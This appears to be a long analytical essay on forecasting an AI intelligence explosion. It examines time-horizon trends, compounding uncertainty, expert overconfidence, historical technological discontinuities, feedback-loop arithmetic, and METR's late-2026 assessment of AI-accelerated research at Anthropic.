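The dates are two years apart, although every rate comes from the same kind of data. Much of the difference depends on which part of the past each forecaster expects to continue. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. Recent periods may be the best guide to the near future, but they contain few models. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thought it was too early to infer a faster trend from Anthropic's model Claude Mythos, because it was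 a single data point and might reflect an increase in training compute too large for the company to sustain.

The starting point is uncertain as well. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent under every variation tried, but that the horizons themselves were less certain. METR had treated the time that people need for each task as exactly known. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is 1.2 doublings, or about five months if the horizon doubles every four months. Counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent and bring the predicted date forward by up to two months.

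Forecasters must also judge how long a horizon the event requires. Kokotajlo cut his requirement for fully automated coding from three years to one because a new model had impressed him. At the rate of progress he assumed, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. Any change in the rate itself adds to these errors and can move a date by decades, as it did for the fitted hyperbolas.

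### Several things have to go right

A date also depends on a chain of assumptions. To forecast an intelligence explosion in 2027, someone might assume that the trend in time horizons continues, that success on tests carries over to real research, that automated research greatly speeds up progress, that chips and experiments don't hold it back, and that nobody stops it. If each assumption has an 80 per cent chance of holding once the earlier ones have held, the chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. For all five to have an 80 per cent chance of holding, each would need a chance of about 96 per cent.

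A sceptic can misuse this arithmetic by dividing any event into enough steps to make it look improbable. Success at one step may also make later steps more likely. An AI that has already mastered real research, for example, is more likely to find ways around a shortage of chips. And if one route fails, another may succeed, which raises the overall probability. The 33 per cent is therefore correct only if the forecaster has estimated each step's probability assuming the earlier steps succeeded, and has included every route. Dividing a forecast into parts is still good practice, and Armstrong and colleagues recommend it because experts generally judge the parts of a problem better than the whole.

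Uncertainty about timing also grows with each step in the chain. If five steps happen in sequence and the estimate for each is typically off by six months, the total is typically off by about 13 months when the errors are unrelated, and by 30 months when they share a cause.

Armstrong and colleagues distinguish steps that need "grind" from steps that need insight. Engineers can often estimate how long it will take to build a larger computer by known methods, which is grind, but nobody can say when a mathematician will have the idea that proves the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open since the nineteenth century. A forecast that extends a trend in computing power or time horizons assumes that grind is enough, or that insights will keep arriving at their past rate. If even one step needs a new idea that comes late, the window will probably be too early.

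### Tests and real work

Most of these forecasts rely on AI test results, but they usually predict a change in the world. Tests favour tasks that a computer can mark. Those are also the easiest tasks for companies to train models on, so test scores can rise faster than the models' usefulness.

In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues tried to include more work that requires judgement. In one task, AI systems had to design new evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If automating AI research requires good judgement about which ideas to pursue, AI systems may reach a long time horizon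 on coding tasks well before they can automate that research.

The technology writer Ramez Naam estimates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI systems succeed 80 per cent of the time on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from test results give task lengths 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. If task length doubles every four months, a 33-fold gap amounts to about 20 months of progress. The gap would delay a predicted date by that much if it stayed constant, and by more if it is growing, as Naam argues.

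Part of the gap probably comes from how people time the tasks. METR's task lengths reflect the pace of a generally skilled programmer, and Naam mentions an estimate that a specialist could be up to ten times faster. If the companies' figures reflect the pace of specialists, a 33-fold gap could shrink to little more than threefold. Naam's test figure may also be off because he extrapolated it from a general index of AI capability.

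The companies' own data show rapid improvement in real work. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. But the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. The average can rise quickly while the hardest parts still need people, and full automation isn't possible until agents can do those parts too.

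Someone who predicts a transformed economy must also allow time to build factories, change laws and persuade customers, and test scores are almost no help in estimating those delays.

### Too much confidence

Even experts tend to be overconfident. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics over about two decades. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that the experts were on average no more accurate than simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue.

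Tetlock didn't study AI forecasters, but there is reason to expect worse from them. Research summarised by Armstrong and colleagues suggests that the type of task affects experts' accuracy more than anything about the experts. They do well on repeated tasks with quick feedback and badly on unique tasks without it. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained, while someone predicting the arrival of superintelligence may wait decades to learn whether they were right.

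People inside AI companies aren't necessarily well calibrated, even though they get more feedback about the technology. In October 2026, staff at Anthropic estimated in informal polls that its latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR, which had spent eleven weeks examining the company's data, called the polls very weak evidence and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace. The two figures measure different things, since employees can do some of their work twelve times faster without the whole company speeding up that much. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, it had already criticised a staff survey for its size and framing, citing its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

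People who forecast their own projects also tend to underestimate how long they will take, which psychologists call the planning fallacy. In a 1994 study, Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked students when they would finish their theses. On average, the students predicted 34 days and took more than 55, and fewer than a third finished by their predicted date. Even when they imagined everything going as badly as it could, they predicted only 49 days on average. Outside observers in the same research did not share this optimism.

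At the start of AI research, the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference proposed that ten people spend two months working out how machines could use language, form abstractions and improve themselves. They expected a significant advance on at least one of these problems. Armstrong and colleagues found the proposal careful and well divided into parts, and the organisers were as expert as anyone alive, but the problems proved far harder than the organisers had expected. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider, correctly predicted in 1965 that the optimism of the time would fade. It is therefore hard to pick out good forecasts by the forecasters' credentials, though one outsider's success is no reason to prefer outsiders in general.

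### Who gains from a date?

A near, exact date is more interesting than a wide range. Tetlock found that the experts whom journalists consulted most were less accurate than their less well-known colleagues. Journalists may prefer confident experts, or fame may make experts overconfident, but either way the public hears too much from people who are too sure. Forecasters who worry more about embarrassment can choose a date fifteen to twenty-five years away, as many AI forecasts do.

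Journalists can also make a forecast sound more certain than it was. Infobae's headline said that Anthropic's models were now advancing twice as fast as before. Only the article below it gave METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times, limited the finding to well-defined tasks and called the estimate very uncertain. Time horizons mean little without a success rate, but Faisal's headline said that AI "can now finish a week's worth of human work" without giving one.

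Commercial interest may add to the exaggeration. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it invited METR in, and evidence that its AI was speeding up its research could have helped the sale. Anthropic also had the right to remove confidential information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Anthropic said that publishing this evidence might help other developers go faster. That may be true, but without the evidence, outsiders have to trust METR's judgement.

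The financial explanation has limits. Anthropic's chief executive had recently called for the industry to slow down, which seems unlikely to raise demand for shares. Employees also see models that the public can't. METR's estimate was higher than one that Anthropic had published with an earlier model because it included unreleased systems. Kokotajlo and his colleagues argue that if nobody at the leading companies thought they could automate coding by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt that it will happen. The confidence of some insiders is therefore at least weak evidence that it will.

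Sceptics have incentives too. Some sell books and newsletters to readers who enjoy seeing experts criticised, and Naam's critique begins with a request for paid subscriptions. Researchers who prefer other approaches to AI gain if the current one disappoints, and companies that want to avoid regulation may prefer to call the danger remote. Sceptics also run less risk of public embarrassment, because someone who says "not this year" every year will be right until the year a singularity happens.

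Incentives on either side are a reason to discount a claim made without evidence, but they matter much less when someone publishes data and a method that others can check. ErnestScribbler posted the code for his reanalysis, so readers can test it without knowing his motives.

### After the date

Forecasters who miss a date often choose a later one, and they may do so in good faith. Suppose a forecaster spreads her belief evenly over the next twenty years, so that her median is ten years away. If five years pass without a singularity, she should spread her belief evenly over the remaining fifteen. Her median is then twelve and a half years from the start, two and a half years later than before, even though her original assumptions haven't changed.

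Other forecasters keep the date but redefine the event, as Kurzweil did when he counted the existence of a few display glasses as a success. Hindsight bias, in which people misremember their failed predictions as correct, makes this easier. Armstrong and colleagues cite research on this bias and therefore advise judging a forecast only by what its author wrote at the time.

An open revision states what the forecaster expected, what happened instead and how far the estimate has moved. Greenblatt had seen reasonably good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, with AI perhaps reaching a 50 per cent success rate on eight-hour tasks by August. When that didn't happen, he said so, and concluded that progress was probably only somewhat faster than before. The AI Futures Project likewise lists its reasons when it moves its dates earlier or later. Open revision lets readers see how sensitive a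 forecast is to a few months of news, though it doesn't make the new date accurate.

### The comparison with prophecy

People who mock predictions of a singularity often compare them with failed prophecies of the end of the world. The best-known study of such a failure is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They had joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, who lived near Chicago and expected flying saucers to rescue them before a great flood on 21 December 1954. According to the book, when neither came, Martin received a message that the group's goodness had saved the world, and members who had avoided publicity began to seek converts. Festinger used the case to support his theory of cognitive dissonance, in which people try to relieve the discomfort of a conflict between their beliefs and the facts. Dawson (1999), in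 *When Prophecy Fails and Faith Persists*, reviewed later cases and concluded that many groups survive a failed prophecy, though he warned against relying too much on Martin's case.

Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, used newly opened archives to argue that the book's central claims were false. The group had sought converts for months before the flood was due, and Martin's follower Charles Laughead had written to editors and lost his job for promoting her teachings. The researchers also influenced the group. One of them, Riecken, let members treat him as a spiritual authority, "Brother Henry". On the night the prediction failed, he walked out in apparent doubt, then returned and declared his faith restored. Martin wrote down the message that explained the failure only after he did this. The group soon dissolved, and none of the 24 volumes of Martin's later teachings defends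 the prediction.

Kelly's evidence is strong on the earlier recruiting and the interference, but it is less clear that Martin and Laughead simply gave up the belief. Martin told a magazine editor that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically, and Laughead said that perhaps "it was our spirits that were lifted". That sounds more like redefining the predicted event than admitting an error.

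In a separate review, *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, Kelly (2025) argues that groups most often collapse after a failed prophecy, and that scholars have missed this because surviving groups are easier to study. The Jehovah's Witnesses survived, and Chryssides (2010), in *How Prophecy Succeeds*, traces how their calculations of the last days changed over four periods, including a new chronology in 1935. But two studies that Kelly cites found that failed dates hurt their recruitment. The popular idea that failure makes believers more fervent therefore has weak support even among religious groups, and is a poor basis for predicting what AI forecasters will do.

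The two kinds of forecast also differ. Martin took her date from messages that nobody else could check, whereas other people can test a trend in AI performance and argue about how far to extend it. Many AI forecasters give probabilities, so an uneventful year can count against them without refuting them. AI has also become much more capable between one missed date and the next, while there was no comparable progress toward a flood. But the prophets took a greater risk of being proved wrong, because everyone in Martin's house could see on 21 December that there was no flood. There is no agreed sign that a singularity has begun, so a forecaster can miss the date without having to admit it.

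## Can a sudden break in progress be foreseen?

Extrapolating a trend means assuming that the future will continue like the past, but a singularity is supposed to be the point where it stops doing so. A true discontinuity, meaning a jump far above the earlier trend, would not show up in earlier measurements. If the break instead comes from a feedback loop, in which each improvement speeds up the next, people should be able to see progress accelerate before it overwhelms them.

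The main accounts of the singularity differ on whether a sudden break could be foreseen. Kurzweil assumes smooth growth with no break, so in his account anyone with the right curve can predict the date decades ahead. Good's intelligence explosion is a feedback loop that starts only once machines can design machines better than people can, so progress may look ordinary almost until then. Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear chain reaction has the same implication, because a lump of uranium slightly below the critical size does not explode at all. Christiano's continuous takeoff should give some warning. Vinge's soft takeoff would give decades of warning, and his hard takeoff would give hardly any.

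### Jumps in past technology

AI Impacts, which also runs the surveys of AI researchers, looked for sudden breaks in the history of technology. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) measured each jump by how many years it was ahead of the earlier trend. Suppose a record stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year. If it now reaches 800, it has made a hundred years of progress in five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The investigation counted every jump of more than ten years and called those of at least a hundred "large". It called a jump "robust" if the researchers judged that the earlier trend had been clear enough for the jump to stand out.

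Researchers examined 38 trends in 21 case studies and found 88 jumps, 39 of them large. Many of these came from thin or noisy data. Only ten events caused a jump that was both large and robust, and such jumps appeared in 12 of the 38 trends (32 per cent).

That share is closer to an upper limit than an estimate, because the researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. AI Impacts (2019) had collected about ninety suggestions, many of them from people who answered its questions on Facebook and Quora. *A prior for technological discontinuities* separately found "big" discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies. If a third of those were large and robust, as its author assumes for comparison, the share would be 8 per cent. Even in AI Impacts' selected trends, large robust jumps averaged about one per trend per thousand years. Most jumps of any size date from after 1800, partly because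 the records are better, so the modern rate may be higher. The two AI trends in the AI Impacts study, chess ratings and image recognition, contained no jump of more than ten years.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events in enough detail to show what people could have seen beforehand in some of them. However, AI Impacts did not count how many of the jumps anyone had predicted.

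| Event | Size of jump | What people could have seen |
|---|---|---|
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | 2,085 years | Telegraphs already worked on land |
| Second cable, 1866 | 1,335 years | The first cable had worked for about a month |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | 227 years | Little, though such a gun may have been feasible for some time |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | 351 years | Aircraft were improving faster than ships |
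| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | About 7,000 years | The recent discovery of fission |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | About 500 years | Rockets were gaining speed faster than aircraft |
| Superconductor above 90 kelvin, 1987 | 140 years | The discovery of a related material the year before |

A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so to cross the Atlantic it must travel at about 7,000 knots, many times the speed of any aircraft then flying. The speed record for carrying a weapon across the ocean therefore had to jump as soon as rockets had the range. No one could have foreseen this from that record alone, but Grace points out that someone who also tracked rocket speeds could have forecast it. The 1919 flight was similar. Aircraft had been improving for sixteen years, but this did not affect the Atlantic record until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing.

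A jump in one measure can therefore happen when a steady trend in another reaches a threshold. To forecast an intelligence explosion this way, forecasters would need a measure that rises steadily towards the point where AI can run its own research. The time horizon is a candidate, but nobody knows how long it would have to be, whereas rocket engineers could calculate the speed they needed from physics.

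Whether an advance counts as a jump can depend on which curve the observer expected. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and AI Impacts put it about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in the size of British warships. But the warships had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola that would reach infinity in the late 1860s, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. As far as Grace could tell, not much happened when that date came. The ship lost money for years, and apparently nobody built a larger one for forty years.

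The pace of progress after a jump may be easier to foresee than the jump itself. Fifteen of the 38 trends changed pace sharply at some point, and in fourteen of those at least one change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors, for instance, had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year and then began rising by 5.7 degrees a year. Grace describes this pattern as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a sudden jump in AI would be a reason to expect more fast progress, but the warning would come after the break had begun.

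### Two transitions in two million years

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, the economist Robin Hanson (2000) fitted two million years of estimated world output with three modes of exponential growth, which he called hunting, farming and industry. Each mode multiplied output by a few hundred and grew about a hundred times faster than the one before. He concluded that this pattern "weakly suggests" that a new mode might appear within a century, with output doubling in days. His earlier paper *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998) had suggested that a faster mode might begin within about fifty years, with a doubling time of between one month and four years.

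According to the 1998 post, the economy was doubling every 15 years in a growth mode that had lasted about a century. If this mode also ends after the economy has grown by a factor of a few hundred, it should last eight or nine doublings, or 120 to 135 years, and end between about 2018 and 2033. If the next mode were a hundred times faster, output would double in about eight weeks.

But three modes contain only two transitions, far too few to show how much such intervals vary. The two transitions also differed in Hanson's fit, where farming replaced hunting but industry complemented farming, which made the industrial revolution a smoother change. Hanson could fit the same history with a sum of four exponentials as well, so the data do not settle how many modes there were.

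Cold Takes' *A Note on Historical Economic Growth* explains that the much faster growth of the past two centuries could be the result of either continuous acceleration or a separate growth mode. If growth accelerates continuously, growth rates would rise noticeably before the next great change. But a new mode could start small inside an economy that was still doubling every 15 years, and it would barely affect total output at first.

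### Flight and the chain reaction

People who expect surprises from AI often point out that inventors themselves have been surprised. Their favourite example is Wilbur Wright, who said he had told his brother Orville in 1901 that "men would not fly for 50 years". The brothers flew in December 1903.

The quotation is genuine, but Wright was recalling an earlier remark. According to the collection Great Aviation Quotes, he said it in Paris on 5 November 1908, when he accepted a gold medal from the Aéro Club de France. Aird (2020), in *Failures in technology forecasting?*, suggests that Wright may have made the story up, misremembered it, or been venting his frustration in 1901 rather than making a prediction. Frustration seems the most likely explanation, because that summer the brothers' glider had produced about a third of the lift they had calculated. In another version of the story, Wilbur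 declared on the way home that man would not fly within a thousand years. Since one account has him saying fifty years and the other a thousand, he was probably not giving a considered estimate.

Wright also told his Paris audience that the shock had made him refrain from all prediction ever since, but his correspondence contradicts this. In *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, a letter of January 1908, he told the engineer that he still held to his prediction that anyone else would need at least five years to solve the problem of flight independently. He noted with some satisfaction that two years had passed since three rivals predicted that the French would surpass the Wrights within three months.

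The stories about nuclear energy also have weaknesses. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading expert on the atom, called the idea of harnessing atomic energy "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard is supposed to have thought of the chain reaction the next morning. In 1939 Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility", and in December 1942 he was running the first reactor. Aird took both stories from *The Precipice*, a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and compared them with Ord's footnotes. According to these, Rutherford's remark had annoyed Szilard into looking for a method, so the dismissal helped to bring about the discovery. There is some debate about exactly when Szilard had the idea and how fully he had worked it out, and Rutherford may even have been trying to hide a possible weapon. When asked what he meant by "remote", Fermi said ten per cent, and his colleague Isidor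 Rabi replied that this was not remote if it meant they might die of it.

Only one of the three quotations, Wright's, is about how long something would take. Rutherford dismissed the idea, and Fermi estimated the chance that a chain reaction would work. Aird adds that Fermi may still have been well calibrated.

Readers of Aird's post had good answers to some of this. One pointed out that if Rutherford's dismissal provoked the discovery, technology looks less predictable, since he could hardly have foreseen that effect. Another argued that the exact figure matters little because Fermi thought a chain reaction was more likely than not to be impossible less than four years before he built a reactor, so he must have lacked most of the information he needed.

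The larger problem is that Ord and Yudkowsky both chose their examples to show that experts can be badly wrong, and both used the same few cases. These cases prove that an expert's "not for decades" is no guarantee, but like the lists of missed AI deadlines, they can't show how often such predictions are wrong.

People working on a technology may see a break coming when outsiders do not. Yudkowsky argues that Fermi knew what was coming three months before his reactor ran, while people outside the project could still have thought it fifty years away. Aird considers this a poor guide to AI, because the bomb was a wartime secret and AI companies have been much more open. As vice-president, Harry Truman did not know that his own government was building the bomb, although Soviet leaders did.

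In *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, Korzekwa (2022) looked at a broader set of cases and found that experts usually disagreed about what would work until something did. Few of the researchers racing to build a laser thought that the winning design was viable. He also found that faster progress on related problems usually came before a major advance, which would give some warning, though he thinks there is about a 50% chance that at least one of his patterns is mostly wrong. Disagreement among experts is therefore a poor reason to think that a breakthrough is far away, but it is also no reason to think that one is near, since experts disagree about ideas that never work too.

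### One loop, many dates

A feedback loop ought to be the easier case, because it leaves a trace in the time that each round takes. Suppose that AI needs 12 months to produce a better version of itself, and that each later cycle takes a fraction f of the time of the one before. The total time, in months, is

12 + 12f + 12f² + 12f³ + … = 12/(1 − f)

as long as f is less than 1. This is the hyperbola of the fitted growth curves, divided into steps. If f is 1, every cycle takes a year and there is no finite date. If f is greater than 1, progress slows down.

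| f | Total time | Delay if f is 0.01 higher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24 months | 2 weeks |
| 0.7 | 40 months | 6 weeks |
| 0.8 | 60 months | 3 months |
| 0.9 | 120 months | 13 months |
| 0.95 | 240 months | 5 years |
| 1 | No finite date | |

An observer could try to estimate f by timing the first two cycles. If the second took 10.2 months, f would be 0.85 and the total would be 80 months, but if it took 11.4 months, f would be 0.95 and the total would be 240 months. A difference of about five weeks in one measurement would therefore move the date by more than thirteen years, and companies finish new AI models too irregularly for anyone to rule out that a five-week difference was due to chance.

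A lower f makes the date easier to estimate but leaves less time to use that estimate. After timing two cycles, the observer has six months left if f = 0.5. If f = 0.9, she has eight years left but only a rough idea of the date.

### What sets the fraction

Suppose that each cycle makes AI researchers twice as fast, but that the next improvement takes more work because the easy ones have already been made. If it takes 1.8 times as much work, each cycle lasts 1.8/2, or 0.9, times as long as the previous one, so f is 0.9. If it takes exactly twice as much, f is 1, and if it takes more, each cycle is longer than the last. So f depends on how much faster the researchers get compared with how much harder the research gets, and a fairly small change in these assumptions can turn an explosion into a slowdown.

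Some work takes the same time however clever the researcher is. Training a large model takes weeks or months on a given set of chips, and factories take years to build. Suppose that 3 of the first 12 months go on experiments that cannot be sped up, while the time for the other work starts at 9 months and halves each cycle. The cycles then last 12, 7.5, 5.25 and about 4.1 months, and approach 3 months without going below it. After two cycles the ratio f between successive cycle lengths appears to be 0.625, which implies a singularity after 32 months. But the ratio then rises towards 1, and the series has no finite total because every cycle lasts more than 3 months. Ten cycles would still take only four years. If each doubled the speed of research labour, the AI would be about a thousand times faster at the work that can be sped up, and many people would call that an explosion even though no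 quantity became infinite.

The dispute is mostly about theory, because nobody has good measurements of how the real ratio behaves and the first estimates of acceleration inside AI companies have wide margins of error. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a 2021 Coefficient Giving report by the researcher Tom Davidson, applies the question to the whole economy and defines explosive growth as more than 30 per cent a year. In ordinary growth models, the number of workers limits what extra machines can produce. If AI lets machines substitute very effectively for workers, more capital produces more output, which pays for more capital, and the models typically predict explosive growth. For people who distrust detailed models, Davidson also argues that growth has sped up greatly over history, so someone who does not know why should give some probability to its happening again.

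The philosopher David Thorstad disagrees, arguing that good ideas become harder to find as a field advances, and that a process with many necessary parts can go no faster than its slowest part allows. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* makes a similar objection using a simple economic model without workers. In the model, output is AK^α, where A is a constant and K is the stock of capital, including AI. If α is above 1, output rises to infinity along a hyperbola, but if α is even slightly below 1, growth eventually slows. On this view, explosive growth follows trivially from the choice to leave labour out of the model.

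Both disputes involve the same arithmetic. If a cycle is one doubling of capital, and people reinvest a fixed share of output, f equals 2^(1 − α). If the first doubling takes 12 months, the blow-up date is about ten years away when α is 1.15 and about 29 years away when α is 1.05. When α is 1, there is no blow-up date. Economists would struggle to tell these values apart even with data from an economy where machines did all the work, and no such economy exists.

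The objection is a fair criticism of any confident date, but it doesn't show that growth will stay slow. Steady exponential growth in this model requires α to be exactly 1, which is at least as delicate an assumption. If α were slightly below 1, growth could still be very rapid for many years before it noticeably slowed. Thorstad's point about ideas is harder to dismiss, because research managers already see what it describes. It would be weaker if the supply of AI researchers could grow as fast as the difficulty of the problems, which again depends on how quickly people can build chips.

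### Signs in the economy

The economist William Nordhaus looked in economic data for signs that computing was carrying the economy towards a singularity. The central sign would be buyers substituting strongly towards computing as its price falls. If the price halves and they use more than twice as much, computing takes a growing share of spending, and the fastest-improving part of the economy gradually becomes most of it. If they use less than twice as much, its share shrinks, and growth depends increasingly on work that computers do not speed up. Other signs would be accelerating productivity growth and a rising share of income for the owners of capital.

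According to the IMF's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025), tests suggest that most of the conditions for a singularity are far from being met. The article suggests this will last for a while because much of the economy is physical, and machines would have to be able to poach eggs, cut hair and soothe crying toddlers before they could take it over.

Nordhaus devised the tests before the current generation of AI, so newer figures could look different, but some would be easy to misread. Heavy spending on data centres raises computing's share of investment whether or not the AI turns out to be useful. Several years of accelerating productivity across many industries, including ones that do not sell AI, would be much better evidence.

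Such evidence might also come too late. At f = 0.5 the whole series takes two years, enough time for only one or two sets of annual accounts. An intelligence explosion that started in software research could be well advanced before it affected services such as hairdressing. Nordhaus's result is therefore strong evidence against the claim that AI has already transformed the economy, but only weak evidence against a forecast that AI will soon take over AI research.

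### When it comes and what it brings

Someone may know when a change will come without knowing how large it will be. Manhattan Project scientists knew they would test the first atomic bomb in July 1945, but Korzekwa notes that their estimates of its power varied widely and that some expected it to fail completely. Conversely, physicists who compared the masses of atoms early in the twentieth century could have estimated how much energy a nucleus held, decades before anyone knew how to release it.

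Vinge's horizon applies only to what happens after the singularity. People might still foresee the arrival of superhuman minds. His argument therefore neither supports a particular date nor rules out forecasting one.

Imagining in detail what will follow a breakthrough does not help predict its date either. In 1963 the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke charted which technologies people had long imagined and which hardly anyone had anticipated. The blog The Technium contrasts AI, which people had imagined for generations before it existed, with the internet, which they had not. People had also long imagined flying machines, but this did not help Wilbur Wright predict in 1901 when they would arrive. In the same Paris speech in which he gave up prediction, he told his audience that they could already see enough of aviation's future "to be certain that it will be magnificent".

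## What do the forecasts of an intelligence explosion in 2027 rest on?

The forecasts rest largely on measurements at one company. On 5 November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was improving its AI about twice as fast as before, and that AI's help with the research probably explained most of the speedup. If so, the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion has already started, though people are still part of it. Five days later, the AI Futures Project forecast that AI would probably take over AI research in 2027.

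### How the dates moved

The project's best-known work, the scenario *AI 2027*, came out in April 2025. It is a month-by-month story in which AI automates programming early in 2027, then automates AI research and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year. The story's timeline was faster than its authors' median forecasts. Kokotajlo, for example, put his median for AGI in 2028.

Over the following months the medians moved later. By the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the arrival of an Automated Coder was late 2029, and his colleague Eli Lifland's was early 2032. An Automated Coder, which is less than AGI, is AI so useful for programming that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it.

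In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues brought both dates forward by about a year and a half. They assumed a shorter doubling time for time horizons and pointed to new models that had kept up with the fast recent trend. They also cited Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, whose sales had reached an annual rate of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) brought the dates forward again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

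| Forecast made | Event | Kokotajlo's date | Lifland's date | Reality compared with *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | About 65 per cent of the pace |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | About 65 per cent of the pace |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | 70 to 90 per cent of the pace |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably 2027 | Probably 2027 | AI's effect on research five months ahead |

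The last column mixes two comparisons, so its differing findings could both be correct. Until August, the forecasters compared overall progress with the scenario and found it slower. In November, they compared only how much AI was speeding up AI research and found it ahead of the scenario.

Lifland changed his mind more than the medians suggest. In August he gave the Automated Coder a 10 per cent chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 10 per cent chance of arriving after October 2070. Less than three months later he thought AI would probably reach a harder milestone by the end of 2027.

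The August forecast used a new method, extrapolating "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, because nobody knew how long a time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The forecasters assumed that the gain, meaning the uplift minus one, doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated that the uplift was then 2, that the gain doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would require an uplift of 20. The gain would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

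That date depends heavily on the starting uplift, which is hard to measure. An experiment by METR found uplifts of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought these were too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Staff at Anthropic gave answers averaging 4 in an April survey. With the same doubling time, a starting uplift of 4 gives September 2027 and one of 1.04 gives spring 2030. METR was already working on a better measurement of how much AI was speeding up research.

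### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. According to the report, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, they saw test scores for unreleased models, records of training methods and computing power, internal surveys, and figures on how much code each team produced. They also interviewed key staff about 15 times and met frequently with two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring the speed-up. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive.

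The main measurement used AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. Since October 2025, AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised it. That range is wider than the confidence interval because it also reflects METR's judgement about how to interpret the evidence.

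Unreleased models strongly affect this result. Three of them, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Mowshowitz concedes that public models alone could support a case for a single step up at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. The case against that reading therefore depends on a few models that the public cannot test.

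METR was confident that the acceleration was not simply the result of Anthropic increasing its training compute faster. It estimated that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but called this figure very uncertain and said other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI mostly helped people with research and seldom contributed to it independently. The 12-fold speed-up that staff reported in October was twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

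The 80 per cent figure is weaker evidence than the doubled pace. Anyone with the test scores can calculate how fast they rose, but working out AI's contribution requires estimating what Anthropic would have achieved without it. According to Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration. That doesn't contradict METR's finding about training compute, because spending also covers researchers, data and computing power for experiments. But it could mean that AI contributed a smaller share of the acceleration.

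In July, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, had tried another way to measure AI's contribution. Anthropic had said that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa argued that if each line was as good and concise as before, all the standard economic models he tried implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Some of his colleagues disagreed. His assumption about the code is questionable because AI can write long-winded code cheaply, and a company may accept code from a machine that it would not have paid a person to write.

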